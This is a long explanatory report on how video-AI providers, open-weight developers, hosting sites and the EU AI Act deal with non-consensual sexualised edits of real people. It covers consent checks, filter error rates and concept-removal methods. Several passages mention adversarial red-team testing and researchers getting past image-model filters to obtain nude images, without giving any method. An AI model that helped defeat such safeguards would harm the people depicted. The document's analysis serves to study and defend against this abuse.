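In November 2026 OpenAI released a tool to detect child sexual abuse material, along with guidance for developers who build on its models, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Detection is simpler for videos of children than for videos of adults, because a provider can block any video that sexualises a child without considering consent.

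### Why an edit is harder to judge than a new video

A provider whose model generates whole scenes from text can refuse to depict any real person and still have a useful product. An editing tool with the same rule would be useless for wedding videos, advertisements and most films. An actress's presence in an uploaded clip is therefore no reason for suspicion, and neither is anything else in the clip, which may already have been shown on television.

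The change may also be too small for the provider to notice without comparing the result with the original, as with the "subtlefakes" on X. In Omni, each edit builds on the one before, so the best comparison is with the clip the user first uploaded.

Even a perfect comparison can't show whether the actress agreed. If the costume designer and the stranger receive identical videos, no classifier can tell from the pixels which one was authorised. The provider needs information from outside the video, and the most direct source is the actress.

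### Proof of consent

Sora 2 had the most developed consent system of the three tools. Users could record a digital version of themselves, which OpenAI first called a cameo and later a character, and choose who could use it in videos. They could see every video that used it, including other people's drafts. They could also delete or report these videos and withdraw permission at any time, according to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025). For videos with real people, OpenAI added classifiers against nudity and "racy output", which could cover some suggestive edits.

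The right of the person shown to see drafts is especially useful against suggestive edits, because they can object to a pose that no filter would flag. But the maker of a Sora draft had already seen it by the time that person could object, and deleting a video from Sora could not remove copies saved elsewhere.

The system was also designed for new videos. It would not protect the actress in the high-necked dress, because her scene already exists and she may never have opened an account.

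Google and ByteDance ask users to prove their identity. To make an avatar with Gemini Omni, users record themselves and read a series of numbers aloud (The Next Web, *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model*). In Google Vids, a video editor for work, people can make avatars only of themselves (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google Vids just became a far more capable video maker*). ByteDance introduced a live check in its apps, in which users record their own image and voice. These checks make it harder to pose as someone else, but film-makers nearly always work with footage of other people, and a costume designer who works with footage of an actress isn't trying to pose as her.

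OpenAI required users who uploaded pictures of other people to attest that everyone shown had consented, under rules that Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* dates to 23 March 2026. A stranger who wants to sexualise an actress has a reason to lie. The attestation may still stop careless users, and someone who has made it can't later claim not to have known the rule. OpenAI treated it as weaker evidence of consent than its character system and applied stricter limits to videos made from these pictures.

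A film production could provide much better evidence of consent. The actress could prove her identity once and then approve the altered scene, or the producer could submit a release that describes the specific change. Few people would do this for a holiday video, and requiring it before every edit would make the tool too tedious to use. The provider would need to ask for this evidence only when an edit makes a real person's body or clothing more sexual.

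### Protected characters

Some tools also block fictional characters. CapCut rejects images that contain copyrighted characters. Sora 2 initially required rights holders to opt out if they wanted a character blocked, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*. Disney can manage this because it has lawyers watching for such policies, but the creator of a small web cartoon may not know that the opt-out exists.

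A block can also miss characters that closely resemble an existing one without copying it. The Next Web (2026) reports that testers of Seedance 2.0 still generated figures that evoked a real person or a copyrighted character without strictly reproducing either. Resemblance is a matter of degree, so every provider has to choose a cut-off, and a stricter cut-off also blocks more original characters that only look similar.

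Character blocks sometimes protect performers by accident. If the actress were playing a superhero in a famous costume, the tool might recognise the costume and refuse the clip. But the woman in the high-necked dress looks like any other character in a drama, so a character block is unlikely to protect the actress.

### Checks on the finished video

OpenAI checked finished Sora 2 videos by running classifiers on the frames, written scene descriptions and speech transcripts. It also used what it calls a reasoning monitor, a model that takes in both images and text and that OpenAI trained to apply its content policies. Such a model should be better than a simple nudity detector at judging context, such as whether a scene shows a medical examination or sex.

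A check on individual frames can miss a change that depends on movement. If an edit gives an actress a more sexual walk, each frame may look like an ordinary picture of a woman crossing a room. Scene descriptions can help if they mention how she walks.

OpenAI tested these checks by collecting thousands of adversarial instructions from testers and running them through a version of the model that did not refuse requests. It then counted how many unsafe videos its filters blocked and how many harmless ones they allowed.

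| Content tested | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity or sexual content using someone's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Nudity or sexual content without a likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |

By these figures, 16 of every 1,000 unsafe videos with a likeness would pass the final check, and the filters would wrongly stop 24 of every 1,000 harmless ones. The results with a likeness are better in both columns. A stricter cut-off alone can't explain that, because it would have blocked more harmless videos. The test videos may have been easier, or the additional classifiers for real people may work well.

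The figures are encouraging, but they cover only generated videos, because Sora 2 did not accept video uploads when OpenAI published them. They include no separate rate for suggestive content, on which the filters would probably do worse.

Google has published less. Google's *Veo 2 Model Card* reports "low violation rates" with the filters on but gives no figures. Google DeepMind describes several kinds of testing for Gemini Omni, including testing by specialist teams that look for weaknesses, but gives no rates. A film-maker or an actress therefore can't compare Google's filters with OpenAI's.

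Outside tests are a useful check on the companies' own tests. In October 2026, security researchers reported that they could fairly consistently obtain nude images from recent OpenAI and Google image models, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026). The report covers image generators, not video editors, but it is a good reason to be cautious about a figure such as 98.40%, because a filter's measured success depends heavily on who tries to defeat it.

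### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose people make a million clips, of which 1,000 are abusive, and a classifier catches 95% of the abusive clips and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 950 abusive clips and 9,990 harmless ones, so only 8.7% of the flagged clips are abusive. It also misses 50 abusive clips.

If the provider blocks every flagged clip, it stops more than ten harmless clips for each abusive one. Having people review the flags instead, at 30 seconds each, would take about 91 hours. For half of the flags to be correct while the classifier still catches 95% of the abuse, it could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of harmless clips.

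The result depends mainly on how common abuse is, as the same classifier shows at three different rates.

| Abusive clips per million | Abusive clips flagged | Harmless clips flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% |
| 500,000 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99.0% |

A provider whose users mostly edit holiday videos therefore has good reason to check flagged clips a second time before blocking them. The last row is closer to Grok's situation in early January 2026, when false alarms would have been a weak reason not to filter.

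With OpenAI's own rates for sexual content with a likeness, the share of correct flags in the first case would be even lower, at 3.9%. The filters would flag 984 abusive clips and 23,976 harmless ones. Ordinary users would probably see fewer false alarms, because OpenAI's harmless test videos came from instructions written to be difficult.

Small error rates also affect very large numbers of people. Users create more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's image models, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). A filter that wrongly stopped 1% of them would block about 30 million harmless images a week.

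### A hundred clips from one film

A longer edit gives the provider more chances to notice it. With a limit of ten seconds per upload, 100 clips cover nearly 17 minutes of a film. Suppose that a classifier is poor at recognising suggestive edits and flags each clip with a probability of only 5%. If the results are independent, the chance that it flags none of the 100 is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.006,

so it flags at least one 99.4% of the time. On this calculation, even a weak check would almost always notice a long abusive project.

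In practice, misses are correlated because the clips show the same actress in the same altered dress, often in the same room. If the classifier misses the alteration in one clip, it will probably miss it in the next. In the extreme case, all 100 clips get the same result, and the chance of at least one flag is 5%, compared with 99.4% if misses were independent. If the film has ten scenes of ten clips each, and only clips from the same scene share a result, the chance is about 40%.

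A provider can't work out the true figure from the error rate on single clips. It would have to test the classifier on whole projects, and none of the published results come from such a test.

Using several checks in a row adds little protection if they all miss the same edits. Two independent checks that each miss 5% of abusive edits would together miss only 0.25%. But if one check looks for requests for nudity and the other looks for nudity in the result, both will miss an edit that only lowers a character's neckline. A third check that compares the clip before and after the edit would add more protection than improving either of the first two.

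Harmless projects also get flagged. If a film-maker submits 100 innocent clips and each has a 2.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, as in OpenAI's test, the chance of at least one block is about 91%, again assuming the blocks are independent. A single flag in a long project is therefore weak evidence against the user, and a provider should find out what the tool flagged before suspending anyone.

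### Watermarks and signed records

If the edit passes every check, the provider adds provenance data. Google puts an invisible watermark called SynthID into every video from Gemini Omni. People can check for it in the Gemini app, Chrome and Google Search, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni*. All three companies have also used C2PA, an industry standard for attaching a signed record to a file to show where it came from. Sora 2 added a visible moving watermark to downloaded videos, and OpenAI kept internal search tools that could trace a picture or sound back to Sora.

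Signed records and invisible watermarks complement each other. A signed record can describe how someone made or changed a video, but a website may drop it when converting the file. An invisible watermark is part of the picture, so it is more likely to survive conversion, but it carries much less information. In an edited film scene, it might show only that someone used AI, without distinguishing a sexualised edit from the removal of a microphone.

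Provenance data can help trace an edit after it has spread. For example, a watermark could have shown whether the "Chuttamalle" clip came from a hosted service, which might then have found the account used to make it. A missing watermark proves little, since many tools don't add one.

None of this prevents an edit or shows whether anyone consented. As with the microdrama advertisements, viewers who see an AI label may still assume the actress approved the new dress.

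### Review of accounts

Providers can also look for patterns in an account's activity over time. For Sora 2, OpenAI combined automatic detection with human review, told users about penalties and let them respond. For requests involving child sexual abuse material, ChatGPT may warn the user or suspend the account, and repeated violations can lead to permanent removal, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts*.

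This review can find patterns that no check on a single clip could, such as a user repeatedly making different women's clothes more revealing. Any one of those edits might belong to a fashion project. But a single suggestive edit of a former partner leaves no pattern, and the review may come after the user has downloaded the result.

Human reviewers may see unreleased films or intimate scenes that the performers agreed to show only to the crew. A provider can reduce this exposure by limiting who sees flagged material and how long the material is kept, but a person still has to look at it if wrongly accused users are to have a meaningful appeal.

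### What strict filters cost

The most obvious harm to film-makers is losing the tool altogether. A director in London can't use Gemini Omni to change a coat in her own footage, even if everyone in the scene has agreed. A filter that wrongly blocks a few clips in a hundred is a much smaller problem for her.

Wrongful blocks still waste time and possibly money. In *Veo 3.1 Fast*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user asks whether Google bills for a video that its filters block after generation. One seller charges $0.30 a second for Seedance 2.0, or $3 for a ten-second clip, so for most productions the charge would matter less than the delay. Providers should waive it anyway, because the customer receives nothing. They should also say in general terms which check blocked the clip, so that an honest user knows whether to appeal.

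A drama about breast cancer, a documentary on childbirth or a film with a love scene will trigger a nudity filter far more often than a car advertisement. If providers tune their filters on average traffic, the overall error rate can be acceptable even when the rate for these films is very high. OpenAI and Google could publish separate error rates for these films, which would also show whether a reasoning monitor handles context as well as it should.

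Adults who make consensual pornography lose the most, because Google's rules exclude explicit material regardless of who appears in it. A performer who wants to remove a tattoo from her own video for privacy has a good reason, but she can't use a tool that blocks explicit footage. A provider could admit verified performers and ask for proof that everyone in the footage agreed. But identity checks are risky for people such as the refugee who concealed their identity in advertisements, and a leak of the provider's records could cause serious harm.

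Even so, general-purpose tools are right to refuse explicit edits of real people by default. A film-maker who is wrongly refused can appeal or hire an effects artist, but an actress can't recall an explicit edit once strangers have saved it. This argument is much weaker for edits to a neckline or a pose, where harmless requests are far more common, so a provider should ask for evidence of consent before refusing those.

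The provider of a tool made for professional productions could ask for that evidence more easily. In October 2026 OpenAI was discussing handing Sora to a start-up that would turn it into a film-making tool, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*. The start-up's founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, Sora's former research lead. The two companies had not settled terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would receive the model's weights. If it does, it will need its own filters and reviewers, since most of Sora 2's safeguards were part of OpenAI's service. But its customers would be companies that already have contracts with their performers, and it could require a performer's written approval before altering an intimate scene.

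## Safeguards in video models that anyone can download

The start-up that may take over Sora could still check every request. Nobody can do that for an open-weight model, so its developer has to do most of the safety work before release, by limiting what the model learns or removing some of what it has learned. After release, the only safeguards left are the licence and the rules of the websites that host models.

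Few developers of open-weight video models say much about their safeguards against sexual misuse. Kamachee and colleagues looked for such safeguards in the documents for ten popular models and wrote to all ten developers, but only one replied.

| Safeguard | Developers reporting it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Filtering sexual material from the training data | 2 |
| Removing abilities after training | 0 |
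| Testing whether the model makes sexual content | 2 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Licence terms against non-consensual intimate images | 5 |

Some of the others may have done more than they reported, perhaps in documents not in English. But the most common safeguard in the table is a licence term, which takes almost no effort to write.

### Leaving material out of the training data

A model trained on very little nudity has few patterns for generating a naked body. Stability AI's image generators provide the best evidence of how much this matters. The company trained the first Stable Diffusion partly on pornography, then filtered out adult material for version 2.0 in November 2022. Users complained, and the company appears to have gone back to training on sexual material for its next model, SDXL.

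Kamachee and colleagues counted the variants of each generation of Stable Diffusion that were labelled as sexual content on one large hosting site. (A variant is a model that someone has adapted to a narrower purpose, such as drawing in one artist's style.) They found 37,075 for version 1, 186 for version 2 and 19,015 for SDXL.

The fall from 37,075 to 186 is more than 99%, but it overstates the filter's effect because people made few variants of version 2 for any purpose. Version 1 had 49 sexual variants for every 100 non-sexual ones, version 2 had 20 and SDXL had 69. By that measure, the filter cut sexual use by about 60%. The true effect is probably between these two figures, since some users said they abandoned version 2 because it could not make sexual pictures. Others disliked how it handled celebrities and artists.

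Filtering can also fail. One video model became popular for making sexual material despite its developer's filtering. The developer wrote only one sentence about that filtering, so outsiders can't tell what went wrong.

A model can combine things it learned separately, so it may be able to generate child sexual abuse material if its training data includes both pictures of children and adult sexual content. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend leaving all pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested this on image generators in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in a dataset, and the best found 94% of them. In a dataset with 50 million pictures of children, that method would miss 3 million.

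Researchers trained models on filtered data and tested whether they could still produce what the filter was meant to prevent, using a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in. They concluded that filtering children out of training data gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones. Further training can restore an ability that a developer has filtered out or removed.

Creţu and colleagues' finding of "none" is compatible with the Stable Diffusion counts because it concerns what a determined person can achieve. The counts measure what large numbers of people do, and many of them give up when a tool is inconvenient.

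Removing children from the training data also makes models worse at ordinary work. The filtered models had more trouble drawing playgrounds, and even young women when asked for a "woman" or "mother". This approach would hardly suit a video model for family films. Leaving out adult sexual material instead would affect most film-makers less, but developers would have to decide what counts as sexual, which is harder to define than a person's age.

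### Removing a concept from a trained model

Retraining a large video model on cleaner data is very expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to make a finished model "forget" one concept, such as nudity. *T2VUnlearning* (Ye, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) does this by training the model to move away from the concept whenever a request mentions it.

As in the editing models described earlier, the network receives a partly noisy video x_σ, where σ is the share of noise, and predicts a direction that helps to clear the noise. The method first calculates a new target for that prediction:

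v_neg = v_θ(x_σ, σ) − η·[v_θ(x_σ, c, σ) − v_θ(x_σ, σ)]

Here c is the unwanted concept and v_θ is the original model's prediction, with or without c in the request. The part in square brackets is the change that c makes to the prediction. The new target is the prediction without c, minus η times that change, so a larger η moves the target further away from the concept. If one number in the prediction is 2 without the concept and 5 with it, the change is 3, and the new target is −1 when η is 1 and −7 when η is 3.

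Training then adjusts the model until its prediction for the concept matches the target:

L_unlearn = E ‖ v_neg − v_θ′(x_σ, c, σ) ‖²

where v_θ′ is the altered model's prediction and E averages the squared error over many examples.

On its own, this would also damage other concepts, because removing nudity from a model may remove a good deal of what it learned about people. Ye and colleagues add one term that penalises changes outside the part of the picture where the concept appears, and another that trains the model to keep its old predictions for a related concept, such as "person".

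The method was tested on HunyuanVideo, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Tencent. With η, which sets the method's strength, at 3, the share of frames containing nudity fell from 78.08% to 12.73%, and a score for drawing ordinary objects fell from 88.57 to 87.00. Raising η to 7 cut nudity to 1.22% but lowered the object score to 73.52. Without the term that protects related concepts, the object score fell to 68.37 even with η at 3.

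### What the newer methods achieve

Two methods are designed to be more selective. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, look for the layer of the text-processing network where a concept is easiest to separate from everything else, and subtract it there. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CleanVideo*, add a component that determines where in the picture, at which step and for which requests to intervene. It then steers the video towards a harmless substitute, for example by giving a naked swimmer a swimsuit.

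| Study | Model | Nudity before | Nudity after | Ordinary quality, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | HunyuanVideo | 78.08% | 12.73% | Ordinary objects: 88.57, 87.00 |
| Xie and colleagues | Wan2.2-5B | 67.3% | 11.1% | Match with the request: 0.2312, 0.1754 |
| Liao and colleagues | HunyuanVideo | 26.8% | 7.5% | Ordinary objects: 0.9640, 0.9620 |

The rows are not directly comparable because the first two studies count frames, whereas Liao and colleagues count a whole video as a failure if any frame shows nudity. The studies also used different requests.

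Xie and colleagues' quality score measures how well the video matches a request for nudity, so successfully removing the nudity should lower it. The fall in the score therefore overstates the loss of quality. But when they made the intervention slightly stronger, nudity fell to 3.2% and the score to 0.0933, which suggests that the video also lost much of the rest of the scene.

Liao and colleagues checked 16 measures of quality on harmless requests. Almost nothing changed on HunyuanVideo. On a smaller model, CogVideoX-2B, the score for showing human actions correctly fell the most, from 0.9375 to 0.8950, which a film-maker might notice.

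Other teams found weaker results for the 2025 method. When Liao and colleagues tried it on HunyuanVideo, the share of videos with nudity fell from 26.8% to 17.8%, or by about a third. Its inventors had reported an 84% fall in frames with nudity. Xie and colleagues found that it lowered picture quality on CogVideoX-2B by about 19%. Both teams were promoting rival methods, but methods also normally do best on their inventors' own tests.

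Even the best of these results has limits for sexualised edits. All three studies tested videos generated from text, not edits to existing footage, where the source clip also guides the model. Liao and colleagues claim protection only while the added component stays in place. A provider running the model on its own computers can ensure this, but a developer can't once other people have downloaded the model. A method that turns "naked" into "clothed" also doesn't prevent suggestive edits without nudity.

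Researchers can also remove a person's face from a model. Xie and colleagues did this for five public figures, cutting the average similarity to the real face from 0.4955 to 0.0151. This could help against newly generated scenes, but it would do little for a performer whose face is already in the footage.

### Models made to depict one person

A general model may draw a famous actor badly and be unable to draw a particular unknown person. Variants made to depict one specific person overcome this limitation. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted how many of these variants anyone could download. They studied image generators, so their figures are only indirect evidence about video.

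They first collected the records of all 34,439 variants that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on one large hosting site from November 2022 to December 2024. These variants had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total. The 2,804 uploaders contributed about 12 each on average, but about half had uploaded only one, and one person had uploaded 975. Of the 100 most downloaded variants, 97 depicted women, and 46 depicted people who work in film or television. Uploaders sometimes applied the tag to little-known people, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

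They then manually reviewed the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of two popular families of image models, from two hosting sites. Of these, 2,081 were meant to depict a real person, and 96% of those depicted women. (The paper gives a total of 2,083, but its figures for the two families add up to 2,081.) They found no sign in any description that the person had consented.

Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, so they can't say how many of these variants people used for sexual images. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants had the tag "sexy" and 0.2% had "nude". Those shares probably understate sexual use, because the site banned sexual depictions of real people and an accurate tag would have made removal more likely. The download figure could overstate or understate use, since one person may download many variants and a single download can produce any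 number of pictures. It also excludes everything that people share privately.

### What hosting sites and payment companies changed

A model's licence can forbid making intimate images without consent, but the developer has little chance of enforcing it against a private user. Enforcement is more likely to work against a business that openly sells an undressing service, or when the developer asks a hosting site to remove a modified version of the model. Hosting sites matter more in practice, because most people find modified versions through a few of them.

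In December 2024, the site with the 34,439 variants banned sexual pictures of real people from its own pages but allowed variants that could make such pictures once downloaded. It was much stricter about children. It had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload variants designed to make child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found none meant for realistic pictures of minors. So the site could enforce a rule when it chose to look for violations itself.

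Payment companies forced a change for adults in 2025. 404 Media reported that, under their pressure, the site first stopped people from earning money with content showing real people and made it harder to find, but its card processor cut it off anyway, and card payments stopped on 23 May. That month the site, which 404 Media called a critical resource for making non-consensual content, banned all variants made to depict real people. It attributed the decision partly to payment companies and partly to new laws in the United States and Europe. A second hosting site "temporarily" restricted both pornographic and celebrity models, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

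Users had meanwhile saved copies of the banned variants. 404 Media found that they uploaded more than 5,000 to another host, where some stayed for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. This was a serious failure by the new host, whose own rules required consent. But 5,000 is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on the first site, so the ban probably made many variants harder to find, even if private copies survive.

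It is uncomfortable that card companies achieved in weeks what the people depicted had not achieved in years. Card companies answer to their shareholders and offer no hearing to a site's users. They also have little reason to distinguish abuse from lawful adult work. The second site restricted pornography in general, although a rule about real people who have not consented would have been enough.

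### The argument over open release

The removal studies are a good argument for open-weight models. All three teams had to change the inner workings of a video model, which they could not have done with a hosted tool such as Gemini Omni. Film-makers benefit too, because a small studio that runs its own model can edit an unreleased intimate scene without sending it to a provider whose reviewers might see it. The studio also can't lose its tool because a company changes its plans, as happened with Sora. Open models also keep a few large companies from deciding what everyone else may make.

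Most of these benefits do not depend on a model's ability to draw naked bodies. A developer can filter its training data, test the model with a limited group of users and then release the weights. Kamachee and colleagues argue for this kind of release rather than a ban on open models. They accept that releasing in stages is harder for a university team than for a large company.

As with the filters in hosted tools, adults who make consensual erotic work would lose the most. They need the same, or very nearly the same, abilities as an abuser, so no filter inside the model can separate the two. Having to use a hosted service that verifies performers would be worse for them than running a free model at home, but it seems fairer than leaving the whole burden on people who never agreed to appear in anything.

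Kamachee and colleagues dispute the more practical objection that, with unfiltered models already on thousands of computers, one careful developer changes nothing. They cite evidence from film and music piracy. Determined searchers can still find pirated copies, but one study concluded that removing links to them from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. They expect safeguards to have a similar effect because many people who make sexual fakes are teenagers with little technical skill.

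The comparison with piracy is imperfect because a pirate can switch to a cheap legal copy, while there is no legal version of a fake nude of a classmate. The unfiltered models of 2025 will stay in circulation, but their results will look worse each year beside those of newer models, which gives careful developers an advantage. What developers release next therefore matters a good deal.

Developers may not choose caution on their own, given how users reacted to Stable Diffusion 2.0. Arkansas has tried to change developers' incentives with a law passed in April 2025. It lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake, if the developer had no reasonable safeguards against it.

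## The European Union's ban of December 2026 and how it would treat these cases

The European Union goes further than Arkansas. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of real people without their consent. A company can still offer a general video tool that someone could misuse this way, but only if it has adequate safeguards.

Before the ban, EU law dealt with sexual deepfakes only indirectly, as breaches of privacy and transparency rules. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's negotiators, spoke of "a lacuna in the law" (Euronews, 2026). Lawmakers filled the gap by adding two entries to Article 5, the AI Act's list of forbidden practices. One is the ban on non-consensual sexual material, and the other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material (INHOPE, *AI-Generated CSAM*, 2026).

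The "Devara" video, the microdrama advertisements and the arrest videos all appeared before 2 December, so no authority can punish their makers under the ban. They are still a good test of how the ban would apply to similar edits now.

### What the material has to show

The ban in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows that person "engaged in sexually explicit activities", without their consent. Most of the detail is in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. Recitals create no duties, but courts use them to interpret unclear articles.

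Intimate parts are "notably" the genitals, pubic area and anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. Neither the article nor the recitals define sexually explicit activity. The term plainly covers intercourse and not an ordinary kiss, but many film scenes fall between the two, such as a couple moving under a sheet.

Material is realistic if it believably shows the person's face, voice or body. The body doesn't have to match the person's real one, so a provider can't defend an explicit edit by pointing out that the model invented what was under the clothes. The ban also applies whether or not viewers are deceived, so labelling a clip as AI-generated is no defence.

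The regulation does not define "identifiable" either. EU data protection law counts people as identifiable even if others can identify them only indirectly. By that standard, an actor whose face is hidden could still qualify.

Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and must be for that particular alteration. This is close to Janhvi Kapoor's argument that each performance needs its own consent.

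### Footage that is already intimate

The ban excludes changes that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor alter the nature of the sexual activity shown. Examples in the recitals include changing the background, adding a text heading and improving contrast or brightness. A studio can therefore use AI to restore an old film with a nude scene without asking the actors again. Removing a sheet that covers an actor in the same scene would increase exposure, so the ban would apply even though the actor had already appeared partly naked.

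The exclusion leaves a gap in the protection of performers. If someone gives an actress larger breasts in a nude scene that she really filmed, the edit exposes nothing new and leaves the activity unchanged, so it appears to fall outside the ban. She may still find it as humiliating as a fabricated scene.

Read literally, the exclusion might cover face swaps, the most familiar kind of sexual deepfake. A pornographic video already shows intimate parts and sexual activity, and putting another woman's face on the performer changes neither. A court would very probably reject that reading, because the woman whose face appears was not exposed at all before the swap and is completely exposed after it. The recitals also describe the exclusion as covering things like "mere enhancement". The Commission could settle the point in its guidelines.

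### Duties of providers and users

The ban treats providers and "deployers" differently. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system other than in a personal, non-professional activity.

A provider breaks the ban by offering a system, such as a nudification tool, whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. A provider of a general tool also breaks it if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material without significant technical modification and the provider has no "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

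A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make the banned material. Someone who gets round a reputable tool's filters to make it is therefore liable. A film-maker who uses a badly protected tool to change a character's coat does not break the ban, even if the tool produces a nude figure by accident.

Providers can still offer tools for consensual erotic work if they can reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. Verified performers could then use these tools for work that general video tools now block.

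### Which safeguards are adequate

The recitals suggest cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, controlling prompts and outputs, filtering content, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on reports. These are examples, and a provider does not need all of them.

Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The wording in the article itself, "reliably prevent", is stricter. Sora 2's filters, which missed a small share of unsafe videos in OpenAI's own tests, would probably have counted as a sufficient reduction.

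Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or learn about from reports. A company that left complaints like Maddie's about Grok unanswered would have trouble showing that it had corrected the misuse.

### Fines and enforcers

National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office alone supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large platforms. Grok belongs to both groups. Researchers disagreed about whether the Digital Services Act covered Grok's separate website and app, but under the AI Act the AI Office supervises them along with the version on X. A national authority would normally supervise a small undressing service built on another company's open-weight model.

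The AI Office can demand documents, inspect premises, order access to a system and make a company's promises legally binding. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover.

Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The limit for large companies is the higher figure, which is the percentage once turnover exceeds €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower figure. An undressing service with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000, less than four weeks' revenue. That might not deter its owners, but authorities can also order a system off the market.

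People can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves. But a depicted person may not know which tool the maker used, and an authority has very little to investigate if the complaint doesn't identify the system.

### The cases under the ban

| Case | Does the ban apply? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| "Devara" video | The content fits | Whether the maker counts as a deployer |
| Microdrama advertisement | Yes, if AI made an explicit scene | How much the scene shows |
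| Arrest video | Probably not | Whether groping is sexually explicit |
| Suggestive edit | Usually not | When a low neckline exposes a breast |
| Animated adult | Usually not | A performer's voice or face |
| Open-weight model | Depends on its safeguards | Whether weights alone are an AI system |

Kapoor is identifiable in the edited "Devara" video, the footage is realistic, and she did not consent. The edit was explicit but the original song was not, so the maker could not rely on the exclusion for existing intimate material. The ban also protects men, so Jr NTR could object too if the edit showed him in sexual activity.

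It is much less clear that the ban would reach the maker. A hobbyist could argue that making the clip was a personal activity. But in a 2003 data protection case, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing something online for anyone to see is not purely personal. A court might reason the same way here, especially if the maker earned money from views. The clip's connection to Europe is also weak. The AI Act covers deployers abroad if people use the system's output in the EU, but it is uncertain whether European viewers watching a clip made for an Indian audience would meet that condition.

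The provider might be easier to act against if investigators could identify the tool. They would then have to show that the tool could produce such edits repeatedly, since a single edit might result from a rare failure of its filters.

A marketing firm that makes a microdrama advertisement works professionally, so it could not claim the exemption for personal use. Tess Dinerstein's advertisement would break the ban if AI made the explicit part. If an editor used a body double and ordinary cutting, the ban would not apply, however similar the result looked. David Eves's case is harder to judge because a video can suggest a threesome without showing one.

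The actors' contracts would give the firm little protection, because a general permission for promotion is not specific consent. Consent may also not be freely given if an actor would lose the part by refusing.

The production company might avoid blame even if it ordered the advertisement and benefited from it. It could say that the marketing firm was the one using the AI system, and the ban has no clear rule for a client that tells someone else to make the material.

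The people in the altered clips of the arrest video are clothed, so the ban would apply only if groping counts as a sexually explicit activity. It probably doesn't, because the recitals describe a ban limited to nudity and explicit sex. The false accusation against the officer, which may be the worst harm in these videos, has no bearing on whether the ban applies.

Another part of the AI Act has required deployers to disclose deepfakes since August 2026. This requirement might apply if the accounts make money from their videos. But some of the arrest videos mentioned AI, so their makers may have met the requirement without helping the people shown.

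**A suggestive edit.** The recitals expressly exclude realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts, so a lower neckline, a fuller figure or a more sexual walk is outside the ban. Transparent clothing could be covered, because it can show the same parts as nudity. A very low neckline could be disputed, because the text does not define how much of a breast must be visible to count as "exposed".

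The same limit excludes the many Grok pictures of people in bikinis or underwear. The ban would cover the more explicit material that AI Forensics found on Grok's own website. People in the milder pictures would have to rely on other rights, such as those over their image or personal data, which the regulation leaves intact.

**An animated adult.** The ban protects natural persons and excludes cartoonish bodies, so it normally doesn't cover an explicit edit of an animated queen. Her voice actor might have a claim if the editor used AI to clone the actor's voice for a sex scene, because the ban also covers realistic audio. Ordinary dialogue kept from the original film would not be enough, because it isn't sexual. The ban could also cover an explicit edit of a video-game character with a performer's scanned face, if the picture were realistic enough.

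**An open-weight model.** The AI Act generally exempts free and open-source systems, but not from Article 5. However, Article 5 applies to AI systems, and according to a recital, a model becomes one only when someone adds components such as a user interface. A developer who publishes a model with a program for running it is probably covered. One who publishes only the weights has a better argument that the ban does not apply, although it would be odd if a developer could avoid the ban by leaving out a simple interface.

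If the ban applies, a licence term against intimate images would hardly be adequate by itself. A removable filter is also weak protection, because under the recitals providers should consider foreseeable ways to get round their safeguards without significant technical modification. Filtering the training data or removing a concept from the model would be stronger evidence of care.

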